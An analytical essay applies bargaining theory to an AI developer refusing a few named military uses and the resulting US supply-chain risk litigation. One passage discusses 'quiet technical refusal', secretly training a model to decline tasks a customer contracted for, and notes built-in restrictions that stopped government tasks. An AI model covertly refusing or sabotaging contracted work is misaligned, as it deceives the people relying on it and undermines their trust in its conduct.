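# Narrow red lines as a negotiating strategy for AI developers under state pressure

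## What is a narrow red line, and how can a state respond to one?

Companies that build large AI models sell access under usage policies, which list things customers agree not to do with the models. A government that buys access may want these restrictions removed. In fall 2025 the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) told Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to drop every restriction and accept a contract term allowing "all lawful uses".

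A developer in that position can sign, or it can defend its whole policy and probably lose the customer. It can also give up most of the policy, accept that military decisions belong to the government, and refuse a few named uses whatever happens. Anthropic took the third course, refusing only lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and the department shut it out of defence procurement, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Is refusing only a few named uses a wise way for an AI developer to deal with a state?

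### Some bargaining terms

A red line is a named use or act that a party says it will refuse whatever anyone offers or threatens. For example, a house painter might agree to work weekends and redo the same wall three times, but refuse to sand lead paint without a mask, whatever the pay. A party using the narrow red lines strategy likewise agrees to nearly everything and refuses only one or two things it has stated in advance.

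In a framing concession, one side accepts the other's vocabulary, account of the dispute or claim to authority, but doesn't change its position on the disputed act. For example, a painter can tell a homeowner, "It's your house, and you decide how it looks," and still refuse to sand.

An outside option is what a party gets if the talks fail. For an employee asking for a raise, it is her other job offer, or the lack of one. The reservation point is the worst deal that a party prefers to its outside option. If a dealer will pay $6,000 for a used car, the owner's reservation point with a private buyer is about $6,000, or slightly less if the dealer is a long drive away.

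Suppose, using invented numbers, that a contract is worth 200 to a developer, but that it includes a disputed use the developer values at −300, counting lost staff, lost customers and conscience. Signing is then worth −100, so the developer should walk away if doing so is worth 0. If the state threatens a penalty of 500 for refusing, it lowers the developer's outside option, the value of walking away, to −500. Signing is then the better choice, although the disputed use is as bad as before.

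Taken literally, a red line is a claim that no threat is big enough to make the developer cross it. Few firms could truthfully say so, since a state can in principle threaten a firm's existence. A developer can more plausibly claim that it would give in only under more pressure than the state is likely to apply. The state also has a reservation point. It should accept a limit if the model with that limit is still worth more to it than the next-best supplier's model. A deal is possible only if some contract is acceptable to both sides.

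A speaker who says "We will never do this" may be stating a true reservation point, meaning that they prefer refusal, with its consequences, to the deal. They may also be bluffing and would sign if pressed. A commitment tactic is a step that makes backing down more damaging for the speaker, taken so that the other side will adjust its demand. A public promise to one's own staff is an example. Unlike a bluff, a commitment tactic changes the payoffs. If half the research team would resign over a retreat, refusing may now be the better choice even if it wasn't last week.

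It is hard for a state to tell a sincere red line from a bluff. One useful sign of sincerity is an offer to leave. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move off Claude if it wanted a different vendor. Such an offer is risky for a bluffer who wants to keep the contract, because the other side may accept, but a confident bluffer might make it anyway.

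### What else a developer could do

Full compliance is the simplest alternative. The developer keeps the revenue, and perhaps some informal say in how the customer uses the product, but complying may not protect it from the state. In the California case, the government argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance whatever the contract said. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, took this as a concession that signing on the day of the deadline would not have spared the company.

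A developer could instead defend its full commercial policy. This protects more if the developer succeeds, but clauses in commercial policies would block ordinary military and intelligence work. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the department permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, so the company was already defending something narrower than its full commercial policy before the final demand.

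Quiet technical refusal means signing the contract and then training the model to decline the disputed tasks. Lin found that the usage policy on Claude Gov, the version for national security users, was "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce technically, and that the company could not see what the department did with the model. A refusal trained into the model works without that access. But it comes much closer than a contractual limit to the sabotage that procurement law targets, and it deceives the customer if the developer hides it. Even open restrictions of this kind carry legal risk. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld Anthropic's exclusion, relying partly on restrictions that the company encodes in Claude and that had more than once stopped tasks for government users.

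A developer can also leave the market, which even people on the government's side of the dispute accept. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) wrote that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business". He objected to a vendor of mission-critical AI staying and reserving control over lawful military uses. Leaving is simple, but the developer gives up whatever influence it has as a supplier, and the state may have the power to stop it from leaving.

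Litigation can accompany any of these once the state has acted, but the protection it offers is slow and uneven. The department had used two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and it filed in both on 9 March 2026 (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). The California court suspended the measures it was reviewing within 17 days. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other exclusion and did not rule on it until late September.

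### The state's instruments

A state's mildest response to a red line is to buy from another vendor. Nobody in the litigation disputed that the department may choose its own AI vendor, and Lin's preliminary injunction expressly left it free to switch. A state can also write its demand into every contract, so that no supplier can sell to it on other terms. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth did this in January 2026 with a memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" provision in all the department's contracts for AI services.

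Cancelling an existing contract goes one step further. US government contracts usually carry a "termination for convenience" clause, which lets the government end the work whenever it chooses. The government then pays for work done and the cost of winding down, but not for the profit the supplier expected on the rest. The supplier's direct loss is therefore roughly what the state was going to spend. Anthropic's agreement with the department's digital and AI office was worth up to $200 million over two years.

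A supply-chain risk designation, which two statutes allow, can do far more harm. Congress passed the forerunner of the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it worried that a globalised IT industry left military systems open to attack. The current text is in the U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The two statutes are similar, but their differences matter to a supplier that refuses to give way.

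| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Secretary of Defense and the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force | The head of an agency |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Feared acts | Sabotage, malicious functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
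| What the firm loses | Contracts and subcontracts for national security systems | Contracts with the agency, and subcontracts on its work |
| Required finding | Exclusion is necessary, and milder measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Who must get notice | Committees of Congress | The supplier, with a chance to respond; the agency head can delay this in urgent cases |
| Court that heard Anthropic | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, the only court open to such challenges |
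| Result in 2026 | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |

Until an amendment in December 2024, Section 3252 required the Secretary to have a joint recommendation from two senior officials, based on an intelligence risk assessment. The department's procurement rule, *Determination and notification*, still requires both. The statute also lets an agency keep its reasons secret, and then bars court review of actions "under such authority". According to an early analysis in Lawfare, the bar may cover only the secrecy, which would leave the risk finding open to challenge.

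The hardest legal question is whether a supplier that openly refuses something can be a "supply chain risk" at all. Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in § 3252, but the D.C. Circuit majority read § 4713 more broadly. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), written for CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to grant it. Neither word required a bad motive, so the company's reasons were irrelevant. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deceptive subversion by "nefarious actors". She warned that the majority had turned any contractor into a risk if it is willing and able to enforce a restriction the department considers unreasonable.

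If Henderson is right about what the majority's reading implies, keeping the list short gives a developer no legal protection, because one enforceable limit is enough. The case can also be read more narrowly, since the majority also relied on Claude's built-in restrictions and on a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing military operation. A supplier with neither in its history might fare better. The law could still change. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, writing on 20 November with the request still pending, expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

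The government can use the Defense Production Act to compel a sale, whereas a designation forbids one. The Act's first title, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the President make firms accept defence orders and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. Wilful refusal is a crime. At a meeting in February 2026, Hegseth threatened designation and also raised the Act as a way to get Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin pointed out that using the Act would treat the company as essential to national security, while designation would treat it as a danger. The Act is better suited to disputes over whose orders are filled first than to disputes over terms of use. Its regulations let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale, and a developer could argue that a usage policy is one of those terms. It is even less clear whether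 the President could make a developer retrain a model. The Anthropic cases did not settle either question because Hegseth chose designation.

A state can put informal pressure on a developer's customers without relying on a statute. Hegseth announced on social media that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Lin found that Section 3252 gives him no such power. The government's lawyers later took a much narrower position. The law firm Wiley reported in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* that they told the court contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the department. They added that the designation did not even stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system.

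Customers react before such clarifications arrive. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars if they remained in place, many times the value of the contract in dispute.

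### Customer or punisher

A state can respond as a customer, by withdrawing its own spending, or as a regulator or punisher, by interfering with the firm's dealings with everyone else. The firm's fallback in bargaining is the value of its business without the state. Withdrawing state spending leaves that fallback intact, while interfering with the firm's other dealings reduces it. A developer with plenty of private revenue can easily withstand the loss of the state's business but may not survive interference with the rest.

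American courts similarly allow the government more freedom to react to speech when it acts as an employer or a contracting party than when it uses its sovereign power over the public. Lin put the measures against Anthropic in the sovereign category because they included a ban across the federal government and a boycott by private firms, and because making a public example of one company is a way to deter others. The D.C. Circuit majority saw a business disagreement. It found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department deemed essential, and that the company's advocacy had not caused the exclusion, according to the passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

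The courts differed partly because they were reviewing different actions. The D.C. Circuit considered only the § 4713 exclusion, not the boycott or the President's order. But the judges also disagreed about motive on much the same facts, so a developer planning to hold a red line can't be sure in advance how a court will interpret the state's motives.

### What "wise" could mean

The strategy can succeed or fail in four ways. The limits may hold, meaning that the contract still contains them or the state goes without the model. The firm may keep its revenue and staff. The harm may not happen, because nobody runs the mass surveillance or deploys the unreliable weapon. The precedent may put the next developer that refuses something in a better position.

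A developer can easily get one of these outcomes without the others. A limit can stay in a contract but prevent nothing if the developer cannot see what the customer does. It can also bind one company while the state buys the same capability from another. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns. A firm can survive by dropping the limits. Shareholders and people worried about surveillance will reasonably rank these outcomes differently, and people who disagree about whether Anthropic was wise often disagree about the ranking.

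Precedent is the least predictable of the four, because when a refusal ends in court, the ruling also applies to other companies. Unless the full D.C. Circuit changes it, the panel's reading of § 4713 now applies to any technology supplier with a government customer, including those that never sought a dispute. If Anthropic had signed or left quietly, the court would have had no occasion to adopt that reading in this case.

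## When does declaring a limit change what the other side accepts?

A dispute like Anthropic's reaches the courts only after bargaining has failed. During bargaining, the developer wants to convince the state that its stated limits won't move, so that the state settles for everything else. Declaring the limits fixed is rarely enough, because a developer that was bluffing would say the same thing.

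### How binding oneself can help

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of how declaring a limit can change what the other side accepts. He considered cases where both sides would prefer any settlement within a range to no deal, but more for one side means less for the other. Each side would retreat from most points in the range if it had to, and the other side knows this, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to accept. A party can shift those expectations by giving up its own freedom to retreat.

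Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him if he says $16,000 is his limit. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with someone else, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller can only take $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gains by making most of his own options worse, which is what Schelling meant when he wrote that in bargaining "weakness is often strength".

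The bet works only if the seller knows about it. When a party stakes its reputation instead of $5,000, outsiders must also be able to see whether it kept its word. Anthropic could not see what the department did with Claude, so its staff and customers would have had trouble telling whether it had broken a promise that Claude would never assist mass surveillance. They could more easily check a promise never to sign a contract that permits mass surveillance, provided the contract's wording becomes public.

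The commitment must also be hard to undo. Schelling noticed that the seller could pay the other party to the bet a small sum to release the buyer. That person would probably agree, since he wins nothing if the house sells for $16,000. A bet with many people is harder to undo. A chief executive who promises his staff that he won't retreat has a similar problem, because the staff can release him. If the state threatens the company's survival, it also threatens their jobs, and they may prefer that he sign. A rule would bind him more tightly if only an outside body could change it, and not before the deadline.

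A commitment also has to come before the other side makes its own. If the seller has already bet that he will take no less than $19,000, the buyer's bet only ensures that there is no sale. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by letter, each of whom may have signed a binding offer before the other's arrives. They can end up bound to incompatible positions even though neither ignored the other. Likewise, a threat can't deter someone who is already committed, and carrying it out hurts both sides for nothing. A limit already in force when the state makes its demand is therefore more effective than one the developer announces in reply.

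It is hard to say which side committed itself first in the Anthropic dispute. The company's restrictions were older than the department's demand, but Hegseth had committed the department to that demand in a memorandum before he threatened the company.

Schelling also warned that a retreat can expose an earlier commitment as a fraud and make the other side sceptical of new ones. A developer that uses the narrow red lines strategy runs this risk if it once described all its restrictions as non-negotiable and then gives up most of them, because the state can reasonably doubt the rest. It would do better to describe any restriction it is prepared to trade as a preference from the start.

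### Ten demands

This invented example shows when a developer needs to declare a limit. A state makes ten demands, each worth 10 to it, and could get 70 from another supplier instead. The contract is worth 50 to the developer before the cost of the demands. Eight of the demands cost the developer 2 each, and the other two cost it 60 each. If there is no deal and no penalty, the developer gets 0.

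| Limits the developer holds | Deal's value to the state | Deal's value to the developer | Does the state accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | −86 | Yes |
| One costly demand | 90 | −26 | Yes |
| Both costly demands | 80 | 34 | Yes |
| Both, and one cheap demand | 70 | 36 | Indifferent |
| Both, and three cheap demands | 50 | 40 | No |

If the developer holds two limits, the state gets 80, which is more than it would get from the alternative supplier, so it accepts. If the developer holds five, the state would get only 50, so it rejects the deal. The developer then loses the whole deal over three extra limits that were worth only 6 to it.

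The developer needs no commitment tactic here. Signing everything would leave it at −86, so it would rather have no deal, and a state that knows the developer's costs will believe its refusal. This remains true if the state penalizes refusal, as long as the penalty is below 86.

A state that understands these numbers, however, can succeed with a smaller penalty by dropping one of the two demands that cross the developer's red lines and insisting on the other nine. Signing nine leaves the developer at −26, so a penalty of 30 is enough to make it give up one of its limits, though not both. A developer with two red lines should therefore expect the state to offer to respect one of them.

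When the penalty is above 86, the developer would rather sign everything than take it, so a refusal is no longer believable by itself. If the penalty is 500, refusing becomes the better choice again only if the developer arranges to lose more than 414 in staff, customers or reputation by backing down. That is a lot to arrange, and it may not work. The developer gets 34 if the state yields and −500 if it doesn't, instead of the −86 from signing. The commitment is therefore worth making only if the state has more than about a 78% chance of yielding. With a penalty of 100, a chance of about 10% would be enough.

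The state's threat may not be credible either. Once the developer has refused, the state gets 70 from the other supplier whether or not it punishes anyone. If punishing the developer would also hurt the state, for example through litigation or disruption to its contractors, the state would rather not do it, unless it fears that letting a refusal pass would set a precedent. Schelling pointed out that such a threat needs a commitment behind it as much as a refusal does. A public deadline from a cabinet secretary is one such commitment.

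### When both sides commit

Economists have turned Schelling's argument into a series of models, most of which start from the Nash demand game. In this game, two players divide a sum of money. Each names the share it wants without knowing the other's demand. If the two demands add up to no more than the sum, each player gets what it asked for. Otherwise both get nothing.

Any pair of demands that exactly uses up the sum is an equilibrium, meaning neither player can do better by changing its demand alone. If you expect me to demand 70%, your best demand is 30%, and if I expect you to demand 30%, mine is 70%. Similarly, in the ten-demand example with a penalty above 86, the two sides could settle on zero, one, two or three limits. The game doesn't determine which number they settle on, though a focal point might.

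The game also leaves no room for second thoughts. Vincent Crawford added them in 1982. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, described Crawford's model and solved a close variant of it, which goes as follows:

1. Both players name their demands at the same time. If the demands are compatible, the game ends, and the players share anything left over equally.
2. If they are not, each player learns what it would cost to back down. With some probability the cost is larger than the whole sum, so that the player is stuck. Otherwise it is zero.
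3. Each player then sticks to its demand or accepts what the other offered. If both stick, both get nothing.

A player makes a large demand hoping that it will turn out to be stuck with that demand while the other player is free to back down. Suppose each has a 30% chance of being stuck, and both learn whether the other is stuck before the last step. If both ask for half, each gets half for certain. Suppose one asks for 90% instead. If it turns out to be free (70% of cases), it can still accept the half that the other player offered, which adds at least 0.35 to its average payoff. If it is stuck (30% of cases), it gets its 90% whenever the other player is free, which adds about 0.19. The total is at least about 0.54, which is more than the 0.5 it would get by asking for half, so the even split is unstable.

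If both players reason this way, 9% of the time both will be stuck and there will be no deal. Dutta showed that an equilibrium with this kind of impasse exists whatever each player's chance of being stuck. If that chance is 90%, they fail to agree 81% of the time. If it is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of impasse. Both players in the model are rational and know the size of the prize, but they can still fail to reach a deal that both wanted.

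Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a more pessimistic result in 2008. Dutta explained that in their model, an attempt to commit succeeds with a fixed probability, however much the player demands. A larger demand is therefore no harder to commit to than a smaller one, so both players demand everything.

Whether that assumption holds matters a great deal for narrow red lines. Dutta found much less conflict when backing down could have any cost from zero upwards and both players got slightly imprecise estimates of those costs before deciding. A bigger demand then leaves the other side with less if it concedes, so it is less willing to concede and its own commitment is more likely to succeed. If both players face the same uncertain cost, impasse disappears because the player who demanded more backs down.

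A developer that holds only two limits is betting that its dispute is like Dutta's second version, where asking for less makes it easier for the state to say yes. That is plausible if the state mainly cares about what it can do with the model. But if the state mainly objects to a supplier refusing anything, it may find two limits as hard to accept as five, and the developer gains little by asking for less.

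*A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996) lets each player announce the share it wants and then back down gradually, at a cost. A player's share increases with its marginal cost of revoking, which is the extra cost of each further step back. A developer that promises to "minimise" military surveillance can give ground a little at a time without obviously breaking its word, whereas one that promises never to allow a named use incurs most of the cost at the first step. Muthoo's players know each other's costs, so they reach a deal and the commitments only affect how they divide it, but in a real dispute the state has to guess how much a retreat would hurt the developer.

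### Waiting for the other side to give in

That guessing can take weeks or months, as each side tries to work out whether the other is really immovable. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models this by supposing that each side has a small chance of being obstinate. An obstinate player always demands the same share and rejects anything less. A flexible player can imitate it by making the same demand and refusing to lower it. If the flexible player offers a compromise instead, it reveals that it is flexible, and the other side then holds out until it gives in completely. The result is what economists call a war of attrition, in which both sides lose by waiting but wait anyway, each hoping that the other will give in first.

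Lecture notes by Levin (2006), also entitled *Bargaining and Reputation*, give a simplified version. Let the developer demand a share D of the gains from a deal and the state a share S, where D and S add up to more than 1. A flexible developer could give in now and take 1 − S. It will wait a little longer only if the chance that the state gives in meanwhile makes up for the delay. The state must therefore give in at a particular rate:

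state's rate of giving in = (developer's impatience) × (1 − S) / (D + S − 1)

Impatience here is the fraction of a deal's value that a party loses each month it waits. The developer's rate uses the same formula, with the state's impatience and 1 − D.

The longer a side holds out, the more likely it is to be obstinate. If a side starts with probability z of being obstinate, the other side can be certain that it is after a time equal to −ln(z) divided by the first side's rate of giving in. Both sides must reach this point together, because a flexible player stops waiting once it knows the other will never give in. If one side would get there later, it is the weaker side and must make up the difference by giving in at the very start with some probability.

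Suppose that the developer demands 60% and the state 80%, that each loses 10% a month by waiting, and that each has a 10% chance of being obstinate. The state gives in at a rate of 5% a month and the developer at 10%. At those rates, the developer would need 46 months to become certain that the state is obstinate, but the state would need only 23 months to become certain about the developer. The state is therefore weaker, and has a 68% chance of giving in at once. Its large demand leaves the developer little to gain by giving in, so the developer loses little by waiting.

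If the developer loses 40% a month instead, and nothing else changes, the result is exactly reversed. The state's obstinacy would become certain after 11.5 months, and the developer would have a 68% chance of giving in at once. Abreu and Gul also considered the case where each side has many possible obstinate demands and the chance of real obstinacy shrinks towards zero. Delay then disappears, and the players' shares are inversely proportional to their impatience, so a developer four times as impatient as the state would get a fifth of the gains.

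A modest demand helps the developer, but a state can cancel that advantage if it can make waiting expensive. A supply-chain risk designation does this by driving customers away while it lasts. A court order suspending the designation, like the one Anthropic won in California, lets the developer hold out longer, which may help it bargain even if it later loses the case.

A standoff can last a long time even if neither side is truly obstinate. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), players can make commitments that wear off at random and then make new ones, and the result is again a war of attrition.

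Abreu and Gul's players cannot leave to deal with someone else, but a state usually has other suppliers. Compte and Jehiel (2002), in *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties*, found that outside options may cancel the effect of obstinacy. If a party would rather leave than accept the other's inflexible demand, the other gains nothing by pretending to be inflexible, and both reveal that they are flexible as soon as they can.

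In the ten-demand example, a developer that holds five limits gains nothing by seeming stubborn, because the state prefers its alternative supplier, worth 70, to a deal worth 50. If the developer holds only two limits, the deal is worth 80 to the state, so a reputation for stubbornness can still affect what the state accepts. Likewise, while the penalty is below 86, the developer prefers refusing to signing everything, so the state gains nothing by seeming immovable about all ten demands.

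The developer has to guess how good the state's alternative is, and that alternative can improve quickly when rival models do. *Outside Options, Reputations, and the Partial Success of the Coase Conjecture* (*Econometrica*, May 2026) models a similar problem, in which a seller doesn't know the buyer's valuation or outside option. When real commitment is very unlikely and many types of buyer are possible, the seller asks a low price, and the buyer accepts at once or leaves. For a developer, the equivalent of a low price is a short list of limits, which it should choose on the assumption that the state has good alternatives.

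### What people do in experiments

Laboratory subjects behave roughly as these models predict, but with more conflict. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, had people play Abreu and Gul's game with some obstinate players among them. Flexible subjects imitated the obstinate ones, but they made aggressive demands more often than the theory predicts, and their conflicts lasted longer. A developer should probably expect a longer delay than the models predict.

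*Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports a more encouraging result from a test of Schelling's idea on 288 participants in Jena, Germany. In each of 16 rounds, a proposer offered a share of €12 to a stranger, the responder. If the responder refused, the proposer got €2 and the responder nothing. In one group, the responder's minimum was hidden. In another, the responder announced a minimum beforehand and the software enforced it. In a third, both players could commit.

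Responders who could commit set an average minimum of about €6.40, close to an even split. In theory they should have demanded €10, leaving the proposer with the same €2 as without a deal, but nobody did. Responders still earned €1.24 more per round on average than when their minimum was hidden. By the last round, agreement was 21 percentage points more likely when only the responder could commit and 26 points more likely when both could. Proposers earned about the same as in the game without commitments, so the responders' gain came mostly from deals that would otherwise have failed.

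This is the best evidence here that a declared limit can help both sides. A proposer who can see the minimum doesn't waste an offer below it, and a moderate minimum gives him little reason to take offence. But the software made the minimum binding, so proposers had no reason to doubt it, and making a limit that credible is the hardest part of declaring one. The players could also aim for an even split, while nobody knows what an even split between a defence ministry and an AI company would look like.

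People are less good at binding themselves when they have to choose how firmly to do it. In *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility*, Chen, Wang and Zong (2023) asked responders to choose both a minimum offer and the cost they would pay for accepting less. Fewer than 40% chose a cost high enough to make the minimum fully credible, although proposers conceded more to those who did. If negotiators outside the laboratory are similar, many of the limits they announce are not fully credible because they would lose too little by backing down, and it is sensible for a state to test a red line before believing it.

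It may be easier to hand the decision to someone else. Chlaß and Miettinen described an experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) in which players bargained through delegates whose incentives the other side could see. Whichever side sent a delegate did better. A developer could do something similar by giving an independent board the final say over a few named uses.

### Do public pledges bind?

A developer without enforcement software will usually rely on publicity. Schelling observed that union leaders stir up their members before wage talks so that they would lose their positions if they settled for less, and that governments do the same with public opinion before international negotiations. The penalty for backing down is called an audience cost.

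Dutta's example is Anna Hazare, an Indian campaigner with no formal power who publicly demanded his own version of an anti-corruption bill and drew unprecedented public support. Hazare would have lost credibility with a huge following if he had retreated, whereas the government had less sympathy to lose, and it eventually backed down. However, that following also made it harder for the government to resist, so we can't tell from this case how much his public commitment contributed.

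In an experiment reported in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz gave over a thousand American adults a story in which one country invades another. Some read that the US president stayed out, while others read that the president threatened to stop the invasion by force and then did nothing. The invasion succeeded in both versions, but disapproval of the president was 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. Many respondents said the empty threat damaged the reputation of the country or its leader.

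Sixteen points is a substantial penalty, but the respondents were judging a hypothetical crisis described in a few sentences. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard, in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), looked for the same effect in real crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders mostly avoided threats that would clearly bind them. Voters cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched an earlier statement, and authoritarian opponents often didn't see the domestic penalty as a reason to believe the threat.

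These doubts apply only partly to a company. An AI developer's staff may have joined because of its stated limits, and they can leave for a competitor within a week, whereas voters have to wait for an election. But staff who care about substance may forgive a broken promise if they think the resulting contract is acceptable. An official who assumes employees do what management tells them may not see their anger as a constraint. A developer that relies on its staff to make a pledge credible has to show the official that they would leave if it broke the pledge.

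A public pledge can also make the state less willing to accept the limits, an effect the simpler models leave out. If the developer announces two red lines on television and the state then signs, the official has given in to a contractor in front of his own audience. In the ten-demand example, the state gains only 10 by accepting two limits instead of using its other supplier, so an official who loses more than 10 by yielding in public will refuse a deal he would have accepted in private. When the penalty for refusal is 500, publicity must therefore make the developer lose more than 414 by retreating while keeping the official's loss from yielding below 10, and publicity strong enough to bind the developer will often push the official's loss above that limit.

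The developer can avoid this by showing its commitment to the official privately. It might show him a board resolution, or let him talk to the researchers who would resign if it dropped the limit. Schelling noted that two sides who fear a stalemate may agree to keep their talks secret for this reason. He also advised giving an opponent who is ready to concede an argument that the concession is consistent with what he said before. An official who has promised never to let a company restrict the military might accept a clause that presents the same limit as the department's own policy.

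If a clause is worded loosely enough for the official to say that he conceded nothing, the developer's staff may be unable to tell whether their company held its line. A company that could retreat without its staff noticing has less to lose by retreating, and an official who realises this has less reason to believe that it will hold its line.

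## Why few limits, and where should they be drawn?

A developer has to choose limits that everyone can recognise, because if its own staff can't tell whether it has kept to a limit, officials can't either. Schelling explained why some limits are much easier to recognise than others.

### "No gas" and "some gas"

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling described asking a small, informal sample of people where they would go to meet someone in New York City if the two had not agreed on a place. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon when asked for a time. Thousands of other places and times would have worked as well, but each person expected the other to think of these. They are focal points, outcomes that stand out to both sides, so each expects the other to settle there.

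Whether an option stands out depends a lot on whether it is the only one of its kind. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one.

Schelling found focal points even where interests conflicted. He asked each person to play one of two commanders, who both wanted as much land as possible without a battle. Without talking, each had to draw the line his troops would hold. Of the 22 people in one role, 14 drew it along the river, and so did 14 of the 23 in the other. Those who drew it elsewhere almost never matched anyone.

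Schelling thought open bargaining works in a similar way. A negotiator who could still retreat further needs a reason for stopping where he does. Someone who comes down from 60% to 50% can plausibly stop there, but if he goes to 49%, the other side will expect him to keep sliding. Schelling tested a stopping place by asking, "If not here, where?" A developer that allows surveillance of up to 1,000 people has no good answer when an official asks for 1,100.

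His best-known example is poison gas, which the armies of the Second World War did not use against each other on the battlefield. They could have tried to allow gas only against soldiers, or only by defending forces, and some such rule might have been fairer. But two enemies who can barely communicate are unlikely to reach the same answers about how much gas to allow, where and when, while both can understand "no gas" without further explanation.

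A clear limit marks where the state should stop but doesn't give it a reason to, so the example is less encouraging for a developer than it looks. In a later passage quoted in *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, Schelling wrote that only the threat of gas in return could enforce the understanding. A developer has no comparable threat. It can withdraw its model if it learns of a breach, but it may never learn of one.

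### One slice at a time

A state can get past a limit gradually. *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) recounts how the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have beaten his rivals in the 1940s by getting them to abandon larger and larger parts of their own party, "like slices of salami". Maass found that these tactics appeal most to expanding states when, among other things, retaliation would hurt them badly and the other side is unlikely to reverse their gains. A developer that depends on a government contract is in much the same position as that other side.

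In the chapter *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling thought a child must have invented the method of eroding a limit in small steps. A child told not to go in the water will sit on the bank with his feet in it. If nobody objects, he stands up, wades about, and goes a little deeper, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

The ten-demand example shows how much a developer can lose this way. A developer that holds both its limits gets 34 from the deal, and giving up one of them would lower that by 60, to −26. Suppose the state splits the demand to give up that limit into twelve steps, each lowering the developer's payoff by 5. If the developer judges each step separately, it gives way six times, because staying in the deal is still better than leaving, which is worth 0. Its payoff is then 4, and it leaves only at the seventh step. But if it sees nowhere to stop later,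 it should treat the first step as the whole demand and refuse at once, because leaving is better than ending up with −26.

An all-or-nothing limit makes the second way of reasoning natural, because the first case breaks the limit, and a developer that lets it pass has no obvious later point at which to refuse. When the limit is "not too much", nobody can say which case broke it.

A party that makes concessions may also change as it makes them. In *Fences on a slippery (snowy) slope*, first published as "Schelling fences on slippery slopes", Alexander (2012) imagined offering Gandhi a million dollars for every pill he takes, where each pill makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. One pill seems harmless, but after taking five, Gandhi would mind the next five less than he would have at the start, and he may go on until he is a murderer. Alexander suggests that Gandhi set a limit of five pills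 before he starts, and give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth.

Companies can slide in the same way. The employees who object most to a concession are the most likely to resign over it, leaving the next decision to people who mind less. So a developer should settle its limits before those employees leave. Gandhi can choose an arbitrary number as his limit because only he and his friend need to know it, but a developer's limit must make sense to officials who would rather not have it.

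### Do focal points survive a conflict of interest?

Schelling's samples were small and he ran no proper controls. Later experiments confirmed that people are good at finding focal points when they want the same thing, but the results are much weaker when they don't.

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, asked pairs of players to choose between two options without communicating. Both players earned money if their choices matched and nothing otherwise. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) gives the figures for a version with options labelled X and Y. When every match paid both players $5, 76% chose X, so two players picked at random would match 64% of the time. When one match instead paid $5.10 to one player and $5 to the other, and the other match paid the reverse, the matching rate fell to 38%, below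 the 50% that players would get by tossing coins. The rate was 46% when $6 replaced the $5.10, and 47% when $10 did.

So a ten-cent difference was enough to ruin a focal point that both players could see. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that raising the stakes made people match more often when the payoffs were equal, but not when they were unequal.

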